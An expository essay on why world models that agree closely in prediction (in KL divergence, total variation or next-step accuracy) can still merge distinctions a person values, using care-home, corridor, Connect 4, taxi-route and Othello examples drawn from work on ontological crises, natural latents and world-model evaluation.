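# Why predictive similarity between world models can hide the loss of distinctions people value

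## World models, and what it means to merge or split a distinction

A world model is a set of possible states of some part of the world, with probabilities for how the states change and for what someone observes in each. Weather forecasters use world models, as do robots that plan a path across a room, and people rely on something similar when they guess what a friend will do next. Two world models of the same place can make nearly the same predictions but distinguish different situations. If a person cares about a distinction that only one of the models includes, the other is a poor guide for her, however well it predicts. The usual similarity scores for models are based on prediction, shared information or internal structure, and do not account for what anyone cares about.

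The standard formal version comes from the theory of decisions under partial information. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) sets it out for a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A POMDP has finite sets of states, actions and observations. A transition model gives P(s′ | s, a), the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. An observation model gives P(o | s′, a), the probability of then observing o. The decision-maker never sees the state, so she holds a belief, which assigns a probability to each state, and revises it as she receives observations.

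Many definitions of a world model include a third component. In *OpenWorldLib* (2026), a codebase that also proposes a definition, the typical model has a distribution over rewards in addition to the other two. Leaving value out of the world model is clearer. The world model then describes what happens and what is observed, and a separate utility function U assigns each state a number for how good a particular person finds it.

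A latent variable is a variable in a model that people don't observe directly but infer from what they do observe. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the example of a die's unknown bias, which can be inferred from its rolls. The states of a POMDP are latent in the same sense.

An ontology is the set of states and variables that a world model uses to describe the world. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an undated essay on the University of Chicago's existential-risk site about whether a future general AI would think in human categories, lists some candidates: atoms and the void, classical physics, quantum mechanics, and everyday things such as tables and people. The essay distinguishes changing an ontology from adding a fact, such as coming to believe that Fido the dog exists. Someone who concludes that there are no such things as dogs, and that the category was an illusion,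 has changed her ontology, and with it the terms in which she can say what she wants.

### Four situations and their partitions

Every usable ontology treats some different situations as the same. Suppose a care home resident is either content or sedated, and her room is either warm or cool, which makes four possible situations.

| | Warm room | Cool room |
|---|---|---|
| Resident content | s₁ | s₂ |
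| Resident sedated | s₃ | s₄ |

A partition puts each situation in exactly one group. A model whose only states are "content" and "sedated" partitions the table into its rows, {s₁, s₂} and {s₃, s₄}. A model whose only states are "warm" and "cool" partitions it into its columns, {s₁, s₃} and {s₂, s₄}.

Ellerman (2021), in *Introduction to Logical Entropy and Its Relationship to Shannon Entropy*, calls a pair of elements from different groups a distinction of the partition. One partition refines another if each of its groups lies wholly inside one group of the other. Equivalently, as Ellerman notes, the finer partition makes every distinction the coarser one makes. The partition with four groups of one situation each refines both the rows and the columns. The rows and columns are cross-cutting, meaning that neither partition refines the other. Ellerman gives an example with the same structure,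 in which someone throws two dice and writes down only whether each came up odd or even.

Counting pairs shows how much cross-cutting partitions can differ. Four situations make six pairs. The rows separate four of these and the columns separate four, but only two pairs are in both sets, those in which both condition and temperature differ (s₁ with s₄, and s₂ with s₃). The columns do not separate s₁ from s₃ or s₂ from s₄, the only pairs in which the resident's condition changes and nothing else does.

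A model merges two states when it treats them as one and another model treats them as two. The other model splits what the first one merges. If one model's partition refines the other's, only the coarser model merges anything. If the partitions cross-cut, each model merges something that the other splits. When both models have two states, comparing only the number of states will not reveal this difference.

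### Using one model's utility function in another

An agent's utility function takes the states of a particular model as its inputs. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described what goes wrong when the agent changes models. He imagines an agent that models the world with classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a fixed temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal depends on atoms. Then the agent adopts a quantum description, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The goal has lost its inputs, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

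His remedy is a translation map φ from the new model's states, O₁, to the old model's states, O₀, where U applies. Each new state t then has the value U(φ(t)), and the combined function is written U∘φ. The map may be random, in which case φ(t) is a probability distribution over old states and the value of t is the average of U under that distribution.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that first believes its corridor has four squares, then learns it has five. The agent wants to stand at the right-hand end. He searched for a map under which each model could stand in for the other. The best one he found sent the new right-hand square to the old right-hand square, and the middle square of the five to each of the two old middle squares with a probability of about one half. The translated utility was 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as one would hope. The corridor is an easy case,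 though, because the map blurs only squares that have the same value.

When a merge combines two states with different values, no φ can recover both values. Suppose a person gives s₁ the value 1 and s₃ the value 0, and the second model has a single state t that covers both. U∘φ gives t one number v, somewhere between 0 and 1. This is too low by 1 − v when s₁ holds and too high by v when s₃ holds, so at least one of the errors is 0.5 or more, whichever φ is used. A random φ with the right probabilities makes v correct on average, but v is still wrong in each single case as long as both states are possible.

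Ellerman's definition of refinement gives an exact test for this. If we group situations by utility, the second model can express U exactly if and only if its partition refines that grouping, meaning that it makes every distinction the person values. A person who cares only whether residents are content can therefore use the row model or the four-state model, but no choice of φ lets her use the column model.

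A split does no damage here unless the two halves end up with different values. The four-state model splits "content" into s₁ and s₂, φ sends both back to "content", and both inherit the value 1. Suppose instead that a faulty φ sends s₂ to "sedated" with probability 0.2, so that s₂ gets the value 0.8 while s₁ keeps 1. One care plan leaves a resident content in a cool room (s₂) for certain. Another moves her to a warm room (s₁), with a 10% chance that she ends up sedated. Her own utility function values the first plan at 1 and the second at 0.9. The translated values are 0.8 and 0.9, so a planner who relies on them will pick the worse plan. She loses 0.1 even though the four-state model makes every distinction she values, because the translation gives different values to two states she values equally.

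One way to rule out harmful merges is to forbid all merges. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) come close to this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, which studies models that learn simple physical systems. They call a latent world model faithful only if different states of the environment always map to different latent states, and if predicting inside the model gives the same result as letting the real system run and then encoding the outcome. They want the first condition so that one model can serve any task defined only in terms of the given states. This condition is reasonable for a pendulum, but it is hard to see how a model of a care home could meet it.

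In *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) argues that a latent state gets better by preserving what its role requires and discarding what interferes, and that preserving more information is not an improvement in itself. Someone then has to decide which merges are acceptable, and they cannot do so from predictive accuracy alone. Kim states as a proposition that a latent state can be good enough for predicting observations while dropping distinctions that affect reward.

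### Why people's values attach to latent variables

A person might avoid needing a translation map by stating her values in terms of what she observes, since observations stay the same when an ontology changes. De Blanc considers this idea for artificial agents and finds it unsatisfactory, because the people who build an agent want it to change the environment, and any signal it receives is only a proxy for those changes.

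Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, makes the broader claim that human values are a function of latent variables in people's own world models. He represents a person as an ideal reasoner who maximises expected utility and whose world model is a network of causes and effects. Most variables in the network are latent. They stand for things like trees, cars and other people, which the person infers from raw data such as light on the retina and vibrations in the ear. The person's utility function depends on the actual values of these latent variables, rather than the person's estimates of them. For example, the person wants other people to be happy, which is different from wanting them to seem happy.

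Wentworth's examples are persuasive. A person can value the happiness of someone she will never meet. She cares whether a smile is happy or a rictus grin, though the two may look the same. Someone who pays to have her name engraved on a spacecraft leaving the solar system wants the name to be there, even though she will never find out whether it is. Wentworth also imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world highly if the pictures happen not to show its mass killings, and the AI may conclude that they prefer such killings to stay out of the news.

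Because U takes latent variables as inputs, two models can agree exactly on what people would observe under every plan and still disagree on a plan's expected value. If U depended on observations alone, they would have to agree on both, and predictive similarity would be most of what anyone needed. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents who assign the same probabilities to everything both can observe but may use quite different latent variables. They prove that the first agent can be sure her latent variable is a function of the second agent's only under a strict condition. Her variable must account for all the dependence between two separate observations, and each observation must be enough on its own to determine it. A resident's contentment does not meet this condition if one look at the resident sitting motionless in a chair leaves open whether they are content.

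Wentworth's claim raises a difficulty, because a latent variable may correspond to nothing outside the person's head. He asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, gives the more ordinary example of depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, while many psychologists regard it as a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. A helper whose model contained only those phenomena would have no "depression" variable to put into U.

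Demski doubts that translation is quite the right response. There may be no good φ, and in that case he would like the helper to fail gracefully rather than use the least bad one. He suggests that the helper use models whose estimates, in the person's own view, track what she cares about. For example, she might well trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed someone is more than her own. This relaxes the demand for an exact map, but it does not help when a model has merged the two conditions, because the model then has no estimate that could track the difference.

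### The care-home example

In the care home example, a resident is content with probability 0.99 and sedated with probability 0.01. Her room is warm or cool with probability 0.5 each, independently of her state. A motion sensor reads "still" or "moving", and temperature does not affect the reading.

| | Person's model | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| States | content, sedated | warm, cool |
| Merges | warm with cool | content with sedated |
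| Probability of "still" | 0.50 if content, 0.60 if sedated | 0.501 always |
| Utility | 1 if content, 0 if sedated | no exact translation |

Model A's figure of 0.501 is the overall frequency of "still" across all residents. The two partitions are the rows and columns of the earlier table, so they are cross-cutting, and no translation map carries U exactly into model A.

Comparing the two models requires a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra log-loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true, where log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. If it rains on half of all days and a forecaster always announces an 80% chance of rain, her extra loss averages 0.22 nats a day (using natural logarithms), or 0.32 bits (using base 2). Total variation is the largest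 difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, which is 0.3 for this forecaster. Each measure is zero exactly when the two distributions are identical, and neither formula includes utility.

The sensor reads "still" about half the time whether the resident is content or sedated, and the difference between those two conditions is all this person values. Which measure of similarity would show that model A has lost that distinction?

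## What close agreement in prediction guarantees about value

People use a world model to estimate the probability of each outcome under each possible plan. If two models give every outcome the same probability under every plan, they give every plan the same expected utility, and a planner can use either. If the probabilities differ slightly, the expected utilities also differ slightly, by an amount that has a simple upper limit. This is the main argument for judging models by their predictions, and it is sound as long as the utility function takes the predicted outcomes as its inputs.

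### From divergence to expected utility

Suppose two models give outcome x the probabilities P(x) and Q(x). The difference between their expected utilities is the sum, over all outcomes, of (P(x) − Q(x)) × U(x). Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the differences P(x) − Q(x) add up to 0, and subtracting a constant from every utility leaves the sum unchanged. Subtract the lowest utility. Every utility now lies between 0 and R, where R is the range of U, the gap between the best outcome and the worst. Outcomes that are more probable under P than under Q contribute at most R times their total excess probability, and the other outcomes contribute zero or less. That total excess is the total variation, TV, so

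difference in expected utility ≤ R × TV.

Swapping P and Q gives the same limit in the other direction. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then connects total variation to KL divergence. Total variation is never more than the square root of half the divergence in nats, which gives

difference in expected utility ≤ R × √(KL / 2).

For the rain forecaster, whose divergence was 0.22 nats, the formula limits the total variation to 0.33, and the true figure is 0.3.

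If a model's estimate of each plan's expected utility is off by at most ε, a planner who picks the plan with the highest estimate loses at most 2ε in expected utility compared with the best plan. In the worst case, the model overestimates the chosen plan by ε and underestimates the best plan by ε.

### The bound in the care home

In the care-home example, the person's model gives "still" a probability of 0.50 for a content resident and 0.60 for a sedated one, while model A gives 0.501 for everyone.

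| | Content | Sedated | Average over residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of residents | 0.99 | 0.01 | |
| Total variation | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.002 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.000002 | 0.0197 | 0.0002 |
| Pinsker limit on total variation | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.01 |

Suppose the home earns a bonus of 1 whenever the sensor reads "moving" and nothing otherwise. Because the average divergence is only 0.0002 nats (0.00029 bits), model A's estimate of the bonus can be off by at most 1% of the bonus's range on average. The actual average error is 0.2%. The same 1% limit applies to any other utility function that depends only on a single reading.

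Model A diverges by only 0.0002 nats even from a forecaster who knows each resident's condition. If nobody records the condition, the person's model also predicts "still" with probability 0.501, and the divergence on a single reading is zero.

### Four premises

The bound is useful for judging a model only under four conditions, and ordinary cases violate each one. U must depend only on the variable that the models predict, and the range of U must be small. Each situation must arise as often as it did when the models were compared. Errors must not build up over many steps.

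The person in the care home does not meet the condition on what U depends on, because she values contentment and the models predict sensor readings. As *The Pointers Problem* argues, most human values are like hers in this respect. Suppose two models share her states and her sensor but disagree about a new care plan. One predicts that the plan will leave 1% of residents sedated, and the other predicts 11%. They give "still" probabilities of 0.501 and 0.511, which again diverge by 0.0002 nats. The expected value of any utility function over a single reading differs between the models by at most 1% of the function's range, but expected contentment differs by 10%. With a less sensitive sensor, the gap could be larger. If the sensor did not respond to sedation at all, the models could make identical predictions about readings while disagreeing completely about how many residents are content.

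If U has a large range, the limit can be useless even when U depends only on observations. Suppose the sensor also registers falls, and the person's model gives a fall on any one day a probability of 0.0002 while another model gives it 0.0001. The divergence is 0.00004 nats, a fifth of the care-home figure. If a contented day is worth 1, a sedated day 0 and a day with a fall −10,000, the models' expected utilities differ by about 1, which is as much as the difference between a contented day and a sedated one. KL divergence gives some protection here, because it becomes infinite if the second model gives zero probability to something that can happen.

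A limit on an average also allows large errors in rare cases. Model A's forecast for sedated residents is off by almost 10 percentage points, but they are only 1% of the home, so the error hardly affects the average. In a ward where half the residents are sedated, the same model has an average divergence of 0.0099 nats, and the limit rises from 1% to 7%. The share of sedated residents can change because the home admits different people or because staff act on the model's advice.

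Small errors can also add up. Suppose a resident who can walk has a 1% chance each day of permanently losing the ability, and a model puts the chance at 0.2%. The daily forecasts differ by less than one percentage point. After 100 days the true probability that she can still walk is 37%, while the model's figure is 82%. KL divergences add up over successive forecasts, so the Pinsker limit grows with the square root of the number of forecasts. In the care home, the 1% limit for one reading becomes 10% for a utility function that depends on a record of 100 readings. For 10,000 readings, the limit is the utility function's entire range, so it guarantees nothing.

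Someone who knows the range, the new frequencies and the number of steps can recalculate the limit and decide whether it is still useful. Recalculating does not help if U depends on something the models do not predict.

### Choosing a translation map by prediction alone

Prediction can also be the standard for choosing a translation map between ontologies. De Blanc gives a small example with complete numbers, in which an agent learns that its corridor has five squares, not four. The agent can move left or right, and its sensor has three readings: left end, right end and neither.

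Besides φ, de Blanc looks for a second map, from old squares to new. To test a pair of maps, he takes a new square, translates it into the old model, predicts the result of a move there and translates the result back. He uses KL divergence to compare this with the new model's prediction for the same move. He does the same in the other direction, makes similar comparisons for the sensor readings, and adds up the divergences. Using a simple search from random starting values, he found several pairs that no small change would improve, and kept the best of ten runs.

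The agent's goal does not appear in this total. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, and the utility function is not part of either. The method therefore gives the same φ to agents with different goals.

The map that works when the goal is the right-hand end does less well when the goal is the second of the four old squares. The second row of his printed matrix gives the values for that goal.

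| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Goal: second old square | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |

In the old corridor, the second square is both next to the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, square 2 is next to the left end, but square 3 is two steps from the right end. A person who wants to stand by the left-hand door and a person who wants to keep two steps away from the right-hand door would have written down the same utility function in the four-square ontology. In the new corridor, square 3 is worth 0 to the first person and 1 to the second, so the map's value of 0.503 is wrong for both.

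This can lead to a bad choice. Suppose one plan takes the agent to square 3 for certain, while another has a 50% chance of reaching square 2 and otherwise leaves it at the right-hand end. The translated values are 0.503 and 0.5, so the agent goes to square 3. If the goal was to be next to the left-hand door, the chosen plan is worth 0 and the rejected plan is worth 0.5.

The ends translate well because each has its own sensor reading, so a map that confused an end with another square would predict the wrong readings and score badly. The squares in between all give the reading "neither" and can be distinguished only by the results of moving. Square 2 is identifiable because one step left from it reaches the left end. Square 3 has no single counterpart in the old corridor, so the map divides it between two old squares.

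De Blanc writes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. At the ends of the corridor the recovery is exact to three figures, but square 3 comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276, and as square 2 or square 4 with probabilities of 0.360 and 0.355. He describes the method as ad hoc and offers it as a starting point for others. Improving it for goals in the middle of the corridor would require information about what the agent wants, because both models already predict the sensor and the moves correctly within their own corridors.

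### When agreement does recover a latent variable

The strongest positive result is Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about when one agent's latent variable must be a function of another's. Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂, and each model has its own latent variable. The theorem uses three conditions:

- **Agreement.** Both models give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
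- **Mediation.** In each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other once the value of the latent variable is known. The latent variable therefore explains everything the observations have in common.
- **Redundancy.** Each observation on its own is enough to determine the value of Alice's latent variable.

A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the observations and each use a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Then Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

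A natural latent is enough because Bob's variable must capture everything X₁ and X₂ share. Each observation determines Alice's variable, so its value is something they share, and Bob's variable must determine it too. Nothing weaker is enough, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially explains whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice's variable would then be a function of Bob's only if X₁ determined it. Bob could equally well use X₂, so X₂ must determine Alice's variable too.

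Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container. Measuring any moderately large region gives almost the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one region reveals almost nothing about a distant one. Two physicists with different theories of gases could both recover temperature from their own variables, provided their theories predicted the same measurements and explained why those measurements agree across regions.

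The theorem also has an approximate version, with errors measured in bits of entropy. Entropy is the average amount of information needed to state a variable's value, so it is zero when the value is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The redundancy error is the entropy that remains in Alice's variable after she sees one observation. The mediation error measures how much dependence a latent variable leaves unexplained. If Alice knows Bob's variable, the entropy remaining in hers is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

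In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always has the same majority as the first, and the redundancy error is 0.058 bits. The coin's bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits, which is small compared with the majority's entropy of 1 bit.

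### Testing the theorem on the care home

In the care home example, X₁ and X₂ are two batches of sensor readings from the same resident, and the latent variable is her condition. If her condition stays the same throughout and the readings are otherwise independent, mediation holds exactly in the person's model. The guarantee then depends on how well a single batch reveals her condition.

| Bits of entropy | 1 reading per batch | 500 readings per batch |
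|---|---|---|
| Condition, before any readings | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Condition, after one batch (redundancy error) | 0.0805 | 0.007 |
| The theorem's limit | 0.161 | 0.014 |

With one reading per batch, the theorem guarantees nothing, because its limit is larger than the condition's initial entropy. The redundancy error of 0.0805 bits is nearly all of that entropy, even though it is close to the coin's 0.058 bits, and it is small only because few residents are sedated. Someone who sets a tolerance in bits without comparing it with the entropy of the distinction she cares about may accept a model that has completely lost a rare distinction.

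Content and sedated residents are much easier to tell apart with 500 readings per batch. A content resident averages 250 "still" readings and a sedated one 300, and the ranges overlap only a little. The best guess from a single batch misses about 11% of sedated residents and wrongly flags about one content resident in 1,800. With 1,000 readings, it misses fewer than 1% of sedated residents.

Model A's predictions now differ visibly from those of the person's model. On a single reading from a resident of unknown condition, its divergence from the person's model was zero. On a batch of 500 it is about 0.05 nats, because model A predicts about 250 "still" readings for everyone and cannot account for the 1% of residents who average 300. It also treats the batches as unrelated, although a resident with 300 "still" readings in one batch is likely to have a similar number in the next. A model that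 predicts long batches correctly and accounts for the similarity between a resident's batches has to contain something very close to the resident's condition.

This success assumes that each resident stays in one condition throughout and that no other condition produces the same readings. At one reading a minute, two batches of 500 take nearly 17 hours, and a resident's condition would change partway through if sedation wore off after six. Suppose another 1% of residents are content but have arthritis, and the sensor reads "still" for them 60% of the time too. Long batches then show which residents move less, but half of those residents are content. However many readings the staff collect, 0.02 bits of uncertainty about sedation remain. A model whose only states are "moves less" and "moves more" would predict the sensor perfectly and merge the sedated residents with the arthritic ones.

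### Objections and replies

Exact natural latents rarely exist when observations are noisy. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, an essay from June 2026, gives a simple example. Alice sees the result of a fair coin flip. Bob sees the same result, except that 1% of the time a separate coin flip replaces it. Because of this noise, Alice and Bob can't each compute something informative from what they see and be certain to agree on it, even though Alice's observation still carries 0.955 bits of information about Bob's. Any practical use of the theorem therefore relies on its approximate version.

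The approximate version also has limits. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, a July 2026 sequel, calculates how small the errors can be when the two observations are correlated and normally distributed. It measures redundancy error as the information one observation adds about the latent variable once the other is known. If a latent variable explains all the correlation, this error approaches half a bit as the observations become more alike, and falls to zero only when they are identical. If the variable may leave some correlation unexplained, the larger of the two errors can be reduced to about a fifth of a bit.

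The essay finds the same half bit for a die of unknown bias. If Alice and Bob each have a long series of rolls of the same length, adding his rolls to hers halves the variance of her estimate. This gives her half a bit of information, however many rolls she already had. The half bit matters little to someone who only wants to know whether a die is badly loaded, because it concerns ever finer decimal places of the bias. In the care-home model, a resident's condition has only two values, so the error can fall towards zero with long batches.

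A more serious problem is that the theorem requires the two models to agree exactly, and approximate agreement in KL divergence is not a safe substitute. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which a channel takes a million random bits and outputs a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. The divergence between their predictions is then about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with a million. Yet the entire input is, to a very close approximation, a natural latent for the agent who expects a copy, while the other agent's natural latent is empty, so the two latents differ by a million bits of information.

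However, these agents do not agree closely in the sense that matters for expected utility. The total variation between their predictions is almost 1, since one expects the output to match the input and the other is nearly sure it will not. The Pinsker bound for 50 bits is above 4, and total variation cannot exceed 1, so the divergence guarantees nothing here. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* says that the two distributions are intuitively very different and that another measure of closeness might be better. It also describes a way to construct latents that behave better in this example. The agents' latents still differ by about a million bits, but their predictions about the channel given those latents differ by only about 100. A later addition to the post proves a general bound for this construction, but calls it mediocre because it gets worse as the number of observed variables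 grows.

One commenter on the post doubted that a sensible agent would look for a single latent variable covering both hypotheses. People who are unsure whether a channel works usually keep the two possibilities separate and try to find out which is true. Another commenter suggested measuring the distance between models by whether they recommend the same actions, which would mean comparing their predictions under interventions.

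*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* proves a similar theorem for agents who look for the shortest description of their data. They need the same data and the same programming language, but not the same probability distribution. In its example, a customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. If the customer classifies drinks by colour and the bartender by alcohol content, the customer may expect a blue drink and get a pink one of the same strength. These classifications cross-cut, like the rows and columns of the care-home table. If the drinks fall into groups that each have a natural latent, and the groups share no information with one another, both agents will find the same groups. The essay does not claim that real drinks always fall into such groups.

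A reviewer of that essay objected that the categories people use in real life also depend on their preferences, because some features matter more than others to a particular agent. The reviewer doubted that such an abstract theory could capture this. The objection seems right to me as a description of the bar. A customer who is allergic to nuts needs to know which drinks contain almond syrup, even if colour and strength explain nearly all the ways the drinks resemble one another.

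People disagree about whether human values in particular would survive translation. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents the conditions as a way to connect the variables inside a neural network with those in a person's own model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is sceptical. In a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he expects an AI's concepts to match human ones fairly well for purely predictive matters such as electrons, but much less well for concepts that depend on the thinker's own internal workings. He puts human values in the second group, along with "easy to understand", which may have no counterpart in a system with no notion of effort. The post mostly disagrees, but gives Yudkowsky's view a 10–20% chance of being basically correct.

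A model could predict everything a person does and still leave out something she values. She may care about the happiness of strangers whom none of her choices can affect, and *The Pointers Problem* points out that her choices then give no evidence of how much she cares. One commenter argued that human behaviour depends on human values, so a system that predicts people well should end up with variables for what they value. This is plausible for values that affect what people do.

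## Accuracy scores that conceal merged and split states

People usually test a learned world model by measuring how often its next-step predictions are correct. If those predictions were correct after every possible history, the model could not have merged two states with different futures. A score of 99.9% does not rule out such a merger, because the remaining 0.1% may include every case in which two particular states behave differently.

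*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves the first point and illustrates the second with a simplified game of Connect 4. Two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns until it is full. A move is legal if the column has room, so the state of the game is the number of disks in each column. A model that ignores the board and gives every column a probability of one in seven merges all these states into one. But if each column can hold 1,000 disks, fewer than 1% of states have a full column, so the model still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

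Vafa and colleagues use the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about finite automata, to detect this kind of failure. A deterministic finite automaton is a world model without probabilities. In each state, the next symbol either leads to exactly one state or is invalid. According to the theorem, any two states of the smallest automaton for a set of sequences differ in which continuations they allow. The Myhill–Nerode interior of two states is the set of continuations valid from both. The boundary is the set of continuations that are valid from the first state but become invalid from the second only at their last step.

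The interior, meaning the set of continuations that do not distinguish two states, can be enormous. Vafa and colleagues show two Connect 4 boards with the same legal next moves. The shortest continuation that distinguishes them has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves do not distinguish them. A next-move test checks only continuations of one move, so it cannot tell these two boards apart.

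Their two metrics use longer continuations:

- **Compression.** The tester picks one state and two different histories that lead to it, then checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. If it doesn't, it has split the state.
- **Distinction.** The tester picks two states and a history leading to each. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model reproduces, and low recall means that the model merges states. Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that is real.

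Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed only if the model gives each step a probability above 1%, because a trained model gives almost every possible step some small probability. The Connect 4 model that ignores the board treats all histories alike, so it has perfect compression and a distinction recall of zero.

### Taxi routes, board games and puzzles

The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". Vafa and colleagues generated three kinds of route: shortest paths, "noisy" shortest paths calculated after randomly altering street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next direction.

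| Training routes | Sequences | Model parameters | Valid next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 89.3 million | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.5 billion | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 1.5 billion | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The scores for valid turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. For pairs of origin and destination not seen in training, 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. But it scored only 0.10 on treating two histories alike when they led to the same intersection with the same destination.

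The random-walk model hardly ever merged states, but it split about half of those tested. Its compression score was 1.00 when Vafa and colleagues counted only single-step continuations, but 0.50 when they included longer ones.

A split does no harm if both halves keep the same value, as in the four-state model of the care home. The taxi model's splits are riskier because the model predicts different futures for the two halves. If a passenger used those predictions to estimate how good it is to be at a corner, her estimate could depend on the route the taxi took there, even if she didn't care about the route.

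Vafa and colleagues added detours to test whether the errors matter in practice. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a valid way to the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were valid.

| Probability of a detour at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
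| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The model that scored best on the new metrics also handled detours best, a difference that the scores for valid turns did not reveal. However, the shortest-path model was trained only on shortest routes, which could explain both its low scores on the new metrics and its trouble with detours, so the result does not prove that bad states caused the failures.

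Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes. It included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. They then added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. Random errors alone therefore don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

Models trained on the board game Othello showed a similar contrast. One trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 and 1.00. When a random legal move had a 10% chance of replacing the model's own at each turn, the championship model finished only 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the synthetic-game model. Training on prediction can therefore produce nearly correct states if the data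 include enough unusual situations, but records of skilled behaviour, which are often the easiest data to get, include few of them.

The last test gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the seating, but it scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The highest compression score in the results table is 0.53, for the largest Qwen 1.5 model, although according to the text no model exceeded 40%. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

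Newer language models have a related problem when they write world models as explicit programs. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) examined 134 such models of games. All of them ran and passed basic validity checks, but only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference model. The most common error was extra structure, which in one game changed how the players could coordinate. The language models also differed in how often they included chance. When they modelled a set of described situations, 10 of Claude's 11 world models involved chance, compared with 1 of 11 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

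### Which states do the models use instead?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked at how a trained model learns something new. They gave every state a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model further on 100 labelled examples, and recorded the labels it predicted for other inputs. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that uses the right states should nearly always give the same label to two inputs in the same state and often give different labels to inputs in different states.

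In Othello, between 99.2% and 99.9% of the models' top predictions were legal moves. The models were also scored on how well they told different boards apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The transformer scored 0.625 on pairs of boards with different legal moves, but 0.458 on pairs with the same legal moves. The four other types of network showed the same gap. The models had partly replaced the board with a coarser state, the set of legal next moves, which was all they needed for their original task.

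Learning to predict moves seems to have encouraged this merging. A transformer given only the 100 labelled examples scored 0.843 on telling boards apart, while one that had first learned to predict moves scored 0.624. This score fell for all five types of network. All except the transformer became better at treating identical boards alike.

The same study included a line of five positions, much like de Blanc's five-square corridor. The three positions in the middle all allow the same moves. The transformer scored 0.626 on telling these apart and 0.710 on other pairs. The middle squares were also the ones that de Blanc's translation map blurred.

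These merges are not always permanent. With 500 labelled examples instead of 100, the transformer's Othello score rose to 0.853. The transformer trained to predict moves also learned to tell which player had more pieces on the board with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for an untrained one, so it must have kept a good deal of information about the board. The 100-example test shows which situations a model groups together by default, when it has little evidence about which differences matter. These defaults still matter to someone who wants to teach a model her values from a few examples.

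Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its force predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's law of gravitation, and three left out distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true states.

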